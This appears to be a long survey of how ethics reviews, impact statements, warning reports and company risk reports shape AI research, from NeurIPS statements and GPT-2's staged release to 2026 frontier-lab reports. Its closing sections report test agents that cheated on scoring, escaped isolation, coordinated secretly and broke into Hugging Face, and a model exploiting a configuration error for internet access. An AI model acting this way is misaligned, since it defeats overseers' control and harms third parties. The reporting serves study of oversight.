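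The statements were usually short. Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 from that year's accepted papers and found a median length of 138 words. About 10% of papers opted out, for example by stating "Not applicable". The share was 25% among theory papers and 2% among applications papers. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis. Statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative", though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure.

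Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 of the statements to see what authors wrote about. Efficiency came up in 30%, bias in 24%, privacy in 19% and jobs in 6%. Some authors described specific dangers in detail, but others added a brief caveat to a list of benefits. One team ended by noting that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities", and that this applied to their method too. In 24% of the statements, authors indicated who should address the possible harms.

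Impact statements are some evidence of reflection, since an author who names a danger has at least thought of it. But this evidence gets weaker as old statements accumulate, because authors can borrow from them. A respondent to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey predicted that authors would soon look to previous years' papers for "inspiration".

Most authors stopped writing impact statements when NeurIPS no longer required them. Liu and colleagues used a program to search the papers accepted in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact", and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 33%. The program could have missed some, although the researchers found none when they read a dozen of the papers it had not flagged. The page limit may also have discouraged authors. The statement did not count towards the limit in 2020, but in 2021 authors got one extra page, which they could use for other things.

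Two music technology conferences, ISMIR and NIME, show a similar contrast. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 37 of 133 ISMIR papers (28%) used an optional extra page for ethics in 2024. NIME requires a statement, and 49 of its 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. But many of these statements were a single paragraph that kept to the wording of the conference's instructions, and few went deeper than funding and participant recruitment. Both comparisons suggest that what authors wrote depended on the conference's rules. If a year of compulsory statements had created a norm at NeurIPS, more authors would presumably have kept writing them.

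Liu and colleagues closely read 231 impact statements from 2021. In 26 (11%), researchers proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in 5 (2%) they had put one into practice. One of those five teams mentioned the environmental impact of training large models and presented its own, more efficient algorithm as a remedy. But efficiency is a common goal in machine learning, so the team may well have wanted such an algorithm anyway.

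Liu and colleagues also read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material to the paper, and only 6% recommended removing some. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were always open to at least some of the suggestions, if there were any. One team promised a real change in method, replacing an image data set that its creators had withdrawn. The team said it had used the data set because an earlier published paper had, which fits the idea that researchers take their standards from what they see colleagues do.

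However, the replies show only what authors said they would do while they were hoping for acceptance. The organisers verified changes before acceptance only for conditionally accepted papers. The 50 papers were also mostly accepted ones, because the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public.

None of these studies could show whether a statement or a review had led anyone to change a research project. Abuhamad and Rheault asked people how they wrote their statements and what they thought of the rule. The other researchers read finished texts and had no earlier versions of the projects for comparison. Nanayakkara and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was too soon to know whether the statements had changed anyone's research, and suggested looking at later papers and interviewing authors.

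### What authors changed after an ethics flag

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied ethics flags at ICLR. They chose ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews after the decisions, whereas NeurIPS and ICML publish a rejected paper only if its authors agree. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026, and found ethics flags on 2,498 submissions. The annual number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026.

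Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. Nishi and colleagues looked for later versions of these in OpenAlex, a public index of research. Authors often change a paper's title or add co-authors between submissions, so the researchers searched by variants of the title, the authors' surnames and important terms from the abstract. They ranked the 6,618 candidates this returned and cut them to 601. They then read each of these alongside the original and kept the 446 they judged to be the same project.

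For each pair, they located the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. "Methods" covered data, models, evaluations and experimental design. "Procedures" covered consent, oversight, data access and release. For example, if a reviewer objected that a data set contained people's names, adding a paragraph about privacy would be a rhetorical change, whereas deleting the names would be a change in the research.

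| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None observable | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 76 papers (17%), the authors had changed methods or procedures. Some had added safety evaluations or new ways of labelling data. Others had introduced consent or ethics approval, removed identifying details, or changed who could get the data. In the other 370 (83%), they had changed the wording at most.

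Four researchers did this coding and met regularly to keep their judgements consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed when they judged the same paper separately. The percentages for each category are therefore less certain than they appear.

Authors who make only a rhetorical change are also not always avoiding the issue. In about half of the NeurIPS ethics reviews that Liu and colleagues read, the reviewer recommended identifying or discussing a problem, and in only 27% did the reviewer recommend reducing the harm. If an ICLR reviewer asked only for a discussion of misuse, authors who added one did everything the reviewer asked. Nishi and colleagues did not separate such cases from requests for different data or a new experiment. The 217 papers with no observable change are harder to defend, although some of those flags may have been mistaken.

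To find out why authors reacted as they did, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers. They deliberately chose a mix: 11 in which the research seemed to have changed, 6 whose authors were already doing something relevant to the concern, and 8 with no apparent change. Authors often replied at length to the ethical criticism and conceded part of it. After ICLR rejected their papers, they left some of those concessions out of the next version. The study gives no count of how often this happened.

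The histories suggest that authors might have felt safe dropping a concession because, in most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the others wrote about technical problems. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, and the others gave it a 4 or 5. Authors in that position would have gained more from fixing the technical problems before resubmitting.

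This fits the argument about penalties in the example of Ana and the hiring tool. Authors who ignore a reviewer during the discussion may lose their chance of publication. After a rejection, that reviewer has no further say and the next reviewers may never hear of the concern, so the expected penalty for ignoring it drops sharply. Authors who agreed with the criticism would still have had a reason to keep the change. The dropped concessions therefore suggest that, at least in those cases, the review worked as an extrinsic measure and stopped working when the pressure ended.

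Nishi and colleagues also invited 25 researchers to be interviewed, and three accepted. One described the new version of their paper as "mostly similar", with another table and more metrics, and thought peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a coin flip.

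The third case is harder to classify. This researcher accepted several criticisms as fair, but thought the main one was really about presentation. The team cut the part that reviewers had focused on, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. Nishi and colleagues present this as an example of authors adapting a paper for publication without redirecting the research, but recruiting 5,000 people is a lot of work, and dropping part of a study changes what it investigates. Three volunteers can't show how common any of these attitudes is.

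### The papers that never reappeared

The 17% figure covers only the papers that Nishi and colleagues could trace. They have no later version of the other 1,411, and they acknowledge that some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag. Abandoning a project would be a bigger change in conduct than adding a safety evaluation, but the study would not count it.

If flags led researchers to abandon or change the research in a share *a* of the untraced papers, the share of all 1,857 papers that changed would be (76 + 1,411*a*) / 1,857. This is 4% if *a* is zero, 12% if *a* is 10%, and 80% if every untraced paper changed because of its flag.

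The top of that range is hard to believe. Authors give up on rejected papers for many reasons, and most reviewers of these papers seem to have had technical objections. Some authors may have revised a paper so heavily that the search missed it, and others may not have published the next version yet. Many of the missing papers are probably from 2026, because that year's papers received 1,100 of the 2,498 flags and their authors had only months to resubmit before the study appeared in September. A figure in the lower part of the range therefore seems more likely, but nobody has followed up on the untraced papers.

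Even the 4% figure could overstate the flags' effect. Researchers often add experiments before they resubmit a paper, and some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes without a flag. Nishi and colleagues did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones. Suppose 10% of rejected, unflagged papers on similar topics also gained a safety evaluation, a consent procedure or something similar in the next version. The flags would then account for only about 7 of the 17 percentage points. If the figure for unflagged papers were also 17%, there would be no evidence that the flags had changed the traced papers at all. ICLR's records are public, so other researchers could make this comparison.

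The study could also understate the effect. It leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, most of which ICLR presumably accepted, and authors have the most reason to cooperate when they have a good chance of acceptance. It also tracks papers rather than researchers, so it would miss a researcher who resubmits a flagged paper unchanged but asks participants for consent in her next study, because she wants to avoid another flag or because the reviewer persuaded her.

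### Carrying flags over and reviewing earlier

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that conferences should still consider an unresolved ethics concern when a rejected paper is resubmitted elsewhere. Authors would have to tell the new conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern. The ordinary reviewers would not see the old reviews or scores, and the earlier judgement would not bind the new conference.

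In its handbook, NeurIPS tells reviewers not to seek out earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, because doing so could reveal who wrote the paper. The proposal avoids this problem by giving the information from earlier reviews to someone other than the new reviewers.

The weakness is that authors would have to report their own flags. A conference could check ICLR's public record, but it usually could not see flags on papers that NeurIPS or ICML had rejected, so an author could hide those with little risk unless the conferences exchanged records. NeurIPS already reserves the right to give other conferences the names of people who violate its code. But a flag may be only one reviewer's suspicion, and sharing it widely could harm authors who have done nothing wrong.

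The proposal would also need many reviewers. NeurIPS asks each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers. At that rate, ICLR would have needed at least 220 people to review each of its 1,100 flagged papers once in 2026.

Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences review the ethics of a project before researchers submit the full paper, while they can still change how they collect data. This would solve the timing problem, but experience with research grants suggests that researchers would also need help. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which nanoscientists applying for British government funding had to list possible environmental, health and social risks. Very few wrote about environmental effects, and none wrote about future social effects. Most listed relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety, and said in interviews that they lacked guidance and felt unqualified.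 The applicants who considered larger effects had involved specialists from other disciplines. An early review would also miss researchers who decide where to publish only after finishing the work.

Hullman makes an easier proposal, that authors discuss possible harms in the related work section and cite experts who have studied them. She argues that most machine learning researchers have little training in social questions but know how to review a literature, and that they often draft that section early. A commenter on her post objected that authors would copy the same fashionable citations from one another. Even if she is right, her proposal would mainly improve what authors write.

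Conferences could control research more directly by making more acceptances conditional. If an author has to remove a data set before publication and someone checks the final version, the author can't promise to remove it and then leave it in. But this works only for papers that a conference wants to accept, and about three quarters of the flagged papers at ICLR were rejected or withdrawn.

The program chairs at NeurIPS already run randomised experiments on the review process, so they could test some of these ideas. The commenter on Hullman's post proposed letting a random half of papers omit the impact statement, then checking a year later whether those papers had worse effects on society. Those effects would be very hard to measure. A trial of carried-over flags would be more practical. All authors would declare their earlier flags, an ethics reviewer would assess a random half of the papers,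 and researchers would compare the next versions. They would need about 400 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 17% to 25% in the share with changed methods or procedures.

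## Reports written to warn AI researchers, 2018 to 2026

Conference reviewers usually see a project when it is almost finished. A general report on the dangers of AI can reach researchers earlier, while they are still choosing what to work on. But nobody has to read such a report or follow its advice, so it can change what researchers do only by changing what they know or what they think their colleagues expect.

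For example, a researcher who builds voice generators may not know that criminals use cloned voices to extort money, and may add safeguards once she reads about it in a report. If she respects the people who wrote it, learning that they are worried too could make her less afraid of looking foolish if she holds something back. She can also use the report's wording to raise the subject, since "this has potential for malicious use" sounds more professional in a meeting than "I have a bad feeling about this". And if the report lists precautions, colleagues who have read it can ask why she skipped one.

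### The 2018 report on malicious use

In February 2017, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met for a workshop in Oxford. A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, described how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to cause harm. Three of the 26 authors worked at OpenAI. The report covered only techniques that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, such as automated phishing, attacks with modified consumer drones, and fake videos for propaganda.

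"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) asked researchers to take seriously that AI is "dual-use", meaning that people can use the same system for good or harm. It recommended that researchers consider possible applications before choosing what to work on, and contact the relevant people when they foresee a harmful one.

Brundage and colleagues also asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result, although the field's habit was to put papers and code online. They suggested studying several options. Researchers could assess the risks of sensitive work before publishing it, or share it only with a vetted group. Developers could let customers use a system through a central service without giving them the underlying technology. They left these as open questions, and doubted that restricting code would be enough by itself, because determined attackers could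 steal it.

Researchers who withheld results at the time usually did so to protect intellectual property, and Brundage and colleagues warned that companies might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than safety required. They wanted anyone who withheld results for safety reasons to explain those reasons publicly, so that others could judge them.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, including a fake news story. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as possible misuses. The company published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It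 called this an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

Three of the announcement's seven authors, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, had also worked on the 2018 report, so it can hardly have persuaded them of the danger it described. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews and gives a fuller account of how the company decided. Employees grew worried as they played with the model during 2018, and some people urged them not to release it before the American midterm elections. One employee remembered generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit around the end of the year and being shocked at how good it had become.

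The employees also wanted to set a precedent while the stakes were fairly low. When Google researchers wrote in January 2019 that a similar system might generate long, realistic articles, OpenAI's staff felt they had to act first. With so many other reasons, the report was probably not decisive and may have mattered more as a ready-made justification. The earliest use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" that Shevlane found was in a 2016 Quora answer, and the report had since made it a recognised category of risk.

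### The stages and what OpenAI found

In May 2019, OpenAI began calling its policy for GPT-2 "staged release". It would publish larger versions of the model one at a time and watch how people used each before deciding on the next.

| 2019 | Parameters | Reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Larger versions might help people produce fake news, abuse and spam |
| May | 355 million | Less coherent than the full model, and many others could already build an equivalent |
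| August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse, and many beneficial uses |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and text only slightly more credible than the previous version's |

The company also let four research organisations study the larger versions before their release. In one study, according to OpenAI, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. Another team showed that extremists, including white supremacists and jihadists, could adapt the model to write propaganda.

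In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues reported that OpenAI had monitored online forums and seen people discussing misuse, but had found no sign that anyone was writing the necessary software. They cautioned that governments and sophisticated criminals would be harder to observe.

These findings don't show that caution prevented any harm. If people did little damage with the smaller versions, it may be because the technology wasn't very useful to them yet. Releasing the full model in February might then have done little damage too.

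Critics objected to both the decision and the way OpenAI made it. The digital rights group EFF complained that the company had shown the full model to journalists before researchers could study it, and had published a list of dangers instead of a proper assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer fixes it. No manufacturer could fix society's vulnerability to fake news, and in February OpenAI had set no date for a full release.

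### Who followed and who published anyway

Staged release depended on other groups that could build the same model. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Shevlane calls the outcome a "partial success", because a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar to the full version.

Several companies limited their own releases. Hugging Face, which usually published its work openly, promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger but followed its schedule out of respect for colleagues who had considered the matter carefully. AI21's decision fits Bicchieri's account of a norm, since the company conformed without sharing OpenAI's view of the danger. The chip company NVIDIA published code for training an even larger model but not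 the model itself. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA withheld the model to avoid bad publicity.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, believed he had reproduced the full GPT-2 model and announced in June that he would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Clark called him and explained how propagandists might use it. The call made Leahy more worried but did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build very advanced AI safely, then argued that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless, but that it was important to establish that researchers could take their time over a model that worried them without rivals rushing to publish. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to be the person who broke the norm. His model turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, but he decided before he could be sure that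 withholding it would do any good.

Others were less cooperative. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. They withheld the largest versions from the public but released the training code, and sent the model to researchers who asked by email. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a model of roughly the same size and ability as the full GPT-2. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and other organisations, and discussed the ethics at length in its paper, but still released a slightly larger model in September.

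This kind of norm is fragile because a single group can defeat it by publishing. Suppose ten groups can build a model, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping it private. The chance that all ten do is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Once one group has published, the others have less reason to wait. The Grover team released its largest model in September, pointing out that similar ones were already available, and an OpenAI employee admitted that other groups' models were part of the reason for the company's own final release.

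Commercial interests also worked against restraint. Google gave free computing power to Leahy, the Brown students and the Grover team, and gave the Salesforce team technical help with its chips. Gokaslan said Google wanted more papers that showed off this hardware. He and Cohen used about $500,000 worth of computing power and wasted most of it. He thought a patient person could have trained a model for under $10,000. He said the head of the Google programme was happy to help but wanted them to release the model quietly.

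Developers continued to use staged release after GPT-2, though not always successfully. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service in 2022, intending to release the model later. Someone leaked the model after 12 days.

### Safety or commercial secrecy

A company that withholds a model for safety can look just like one protecting its profits. In 2020, OpenAI gave people access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an online interface instead of letting them download it. Brundage and colleagues had suggested this kind of central access two years earlier, borrowing the idea from companies that already sold services such as image recognition this way. Central access lets a developer cut off people who misuse the system, but it also lets the developer charge for every use and makes the system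 harder to copy.

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing details such as the model's size and how it had assembled the training data. GPT-2 is better evidence that the company withheld a model for safety reasons, because it named particular misuses, let outsiders study the model, and published it free of charge after nine months. Facebook's refusal in 2019 to publish the code of a poker program may be clearer evidence still, since its stated worry was that people would use the program to cheat online, and Facebook did not sell poker software.

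EFF warned in 2019 that other large laboratories might treat OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as permission to publish less. Several leading companies became more secretive in the following years. But their models also became far more valuable, so they would have had a reason to hide the details even if OpenAI had not withheld GPT-2.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In March 2019, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited researchers and managers to a dinner to discuss publication. The guests could not agree on whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing research. According to a Partnership employee whom Shevlane interviewed, one senior manager left keen to look into adding such a check to their company's review process. Shevlane's thesis does not report whether the company added one.

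Two years later, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences and how much computing power it took, which indicates how easily others could copy it.
2. They should make it normal to discuss such consequences with colleagues.
3. Research leaders should review the possible consequences early, when a team can still change its plans.
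4. They should praise researchers who identify problems.
5. Conferences and journals should judge how well authors discuss the consequences of their work.
6. A separate, multidisciplinary panel should decide what to do about papers that pose serious risks, for example by removing details or limiting access to the code.

The fifth and sixth recommendations rightly keep two judgements apart. If a conference rejected papers for describing a serious danger, authors would learn to leave dangers out. The Partnership also suggested that researchers who make bigger advances should discuss the consequences in more depth, but worried that this might tempt some to play down their results. That seems a minor problem, since researchers build careers on claiming large contributions.

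The recommendations are hard to credit with much change. NeurIPS announced its checklist, which partly overlaps with them, in March 2021, two months before they were published. Solaiman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Salesforce had tried a process based on the Partnership's early work when deciding whether to release its language model, but Salesforce released the model.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked whether institutions should discuss the ethical implications of research before publishing it. Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or thought it deserved higher priority, were more likely to agree. This doesn't show that reading about the risks changed their minds, because people who already favour caution may be more likely to read about safety. It also doesn't show whether they held back any of their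 own work.

### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known general report on AI risk today is the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, when the participating countries backed a shared scientific assessment. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, appeared in 2024. The first full edition, by Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, followed in 2025, and the second appeared in February 2026.

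The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these experts had full discretion over the content. Governments could therefore comment formally but had no veto.

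Brundage and colleagues addressed researchers directly, but the international report is mainly for policymakers. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry notes. The 2025 edition sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and reviewed technical ways to reduce them. The 2026 edition focuses on risks from the most capable AI systems. It advises developers to combine several safeguards, according to a summary by the research institute IISD, and highlights three practices: working out how someone could exploit a system, testing it for dangerous abilities, and reporting incidents.

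Developers could treat these as a list of expected precautions. Researchers might get more from the report's account of open questions, which can become research projects. In the interim version, the British government wrote that it hoped the report would encourage research to fill such gaps in knowledge.

Neither edition has a well-known case like that of GPT-2, where OpenAI changed a release and researchers later traced how others responded. A company that follows the recommended practices may not have learned them from the report. OpenAI, for example, was already studying potential attackers and testing for misuse in 2019. Citations would also be weak evidence, because an author can cite the report in an impact statement without changing the project. Interviews like Shevlane's, with researchers who recently switched topics or delayed a release, would be more useful. The report might also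 affect conduct through legislation, but companies would then be obeying a law, whether or not their researchers had read the report.

### Warnings as advertisements

A public warning can give malicious people ideas. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that a detailed discussion of misuse might serve as a "roadmap", and suggested that conferences could let reviewers see it but remove parts before publication. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media coverage of GPT-2's announcement had prompted online discussions of misuse. But those discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to lack the skills to do much.

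The announcement also attracted people who did have the skills. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 seem mysterious and forbidden, and that "it was much cooler to do something scary". A company that wants to delay copying might therefore do better to say less about what it has built, though outsiders would then find it harder to prepare or to check its reasons for secrecy.

Whether a warning is worth this risk depends partly on what its readers can do about the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but that this may not be true of AI research. A manufacturer can usually fix faulty software, but fake text is harder to defend against. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's output, which the company considered too low to rely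 on the detector alone. Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that large language models were the best tools for detecting such text, so withholding them slowed defenders. This is a good argument for giving researchers access, though it is weaker as a case for giving everyone access.

Other critics suspected that the warning was promotion. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) cites the researcher Lipton, who suggested that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. OpenAI had invited some of this suspicion by briefing journalists first, and it ended its explanation of the release strategy with a note that it was hiring. But an employee told Shevlane that the staff had expected a hostile reaction and gone ahead anyway. An employee has an obvious interest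 in saying so, and the company may well have wanted both caution and attention.

Shevlane argues that even a sincere warning can sound like boasting, because a new and powerful ability earns scientific credit and may also create a danger. A laboratory that draws attention to the danger therefore also appears to claim the credit. Academics already resented how well company laboratories marketed their papers. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped to build Grover and copied the staged release, praised OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Bengio's co-authors, when writing about the field as a whole, are less likely to be accused of boasting than a company writing about its own product.

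## Risk reports that AI companies publish about their own models

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish several kinds of document about the dangers of their models. The most familiar is the system card, which accompanies a new model and describes how the company tested it, what went wrong and which safeguards it added. A periodic risk report covers all of a company's models up to a certain date. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce safety documents before continuing their most advanced training runs, but described full safety cases as something the company was still working towards.

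California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, makes some reports compulsory. According to TensorFeed, the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model when they release it. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies instead prepare technical documents for EU officials to review, according to CIO Dive. Regulators can question a company about a confidential report, but the report can't embarrass the company in front of customers or future employees.

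### Anthropic's February 2026 report

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. In more than 100 pages, Anthropic estimated how likely its models were to contribute to several kinds of catastrophe, given the models' abilities and the company's safeguards. It redacted one appendix entirely.

One section of Anthropic's risk report dealt with automated research and development, the possibility that models would do scientific and technical work well enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, checked the argument with access to some unpublished material. It wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that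 it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. That doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high, since the conclusion could be correct even if the report didn't adequately support it.

Anthropic then planned changes to the text, and METR updated its review to account for them. METR (2026) published both versions of the review, listed the differences between them, and wrote that it expected the public report to change accordingly. METR described an effect on what Anthropic wrote, but nobody has shown that the review changed how Anthropic's researchers trained or tested a model.

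In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says the trust had not used this power for the August edition and should do so next time. It also points out that the August edition covered events only up to 15 July, which already seemed a long time ago. OpenAI disclosed the year's best-known accident on 21 July.

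### How publication might discipline staff

A company that has promised to report on a particular danger has to ask somebody to look for it. An engineer who suspects that a model could help hackers no longer has to persuade her manager that a month of testing is worthwhile, since the company has to answer the question in its report anyway. This is probably the most useful effect of risk reports on researchers' own work, though outsiders rarely see it.

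Publication also makes it harder for a company to change its plans without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had given any model that rating. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for such a model. Once the rating was public, anyone could ask whether those safeguards were in place.

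But a company may accept the embarrassment. When Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3 in 2026, Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He could make this criticism because Anthropic had published both versions, but the company still went ahead with the new policy.

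Third, if every company published the results of similar tests, customers could avoid the worst performer and researchers could refuse to work there. But companies choose different tests, so outsiders have had to make their own comparisons.

### Grades and rankings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies on matters such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Six companies appeared in each of the first three editions.

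| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) | D | F | D |

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Meta promised to publish a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI by the Paris summit in February 2025. It received an F in December 2024, published its first framework two months later, and got a D in the next edition. The earlier promise explains the framework's timing better than the F does.

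Small changes in the table may also mean little, because the institute changed its questions and its experts between editions. Zhipu fell to an F and then returned to a D within a year. The experts also rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company can raise its grade by releasing a document about something it was already doing.

Outsiders can also measure what models do instead of what companies publish. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its own tests. It counted a model as cheating if the model left the permitted scope of a test or broke the rules. It used another AI model to find such behaviour, and treated the results as lower bounds because that model could miss cases. A C for "governance" gives an engineer little to work on, but a developer can respond to a poor result on a test like this by retraining the model.

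Tests of released models can miss dangers inside a company. OpenAI's worst known accident mainly involved a model it never intended to release.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents, mostly trying to cheat on the test, found ways to exchange messages and get online. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

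Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and made the connection public on 21 July. OpenAI's first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) called the attack unprecedented and promised a full technical report. The company later admitted that one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July had not understood how significant this was.

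On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding a more detailed explanation, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. A few days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page account. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original announcement (Fortune, 2026) and published its full technical report on 26 August.

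METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, published their own investigation at about the same time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system.

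OpenAI did not pay for the investigation. It supplied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and let three investigators work in its offices for a total of six days. Their statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), adds that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text. But their agreement with OpenAI limited the work to the agents' behaviour, so they did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned repairs were adequate, or how far the breach had spread. Their report is therefore good evidence about the models but provides little evidence of whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

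### Two pauses and new rules

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The company now required automated monitoring of a much wider range of training and tests, and estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

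A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. The KQED headline *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* raises a further concern.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the resulting rules. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now trains models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment and another before release. OpenAI had also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

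These were decisions by an employer, the last of the five kinds of outcome. They changed what researchers could do, for example by putting a training run on hold, whether or not the researchers agreed or had become more cautious.

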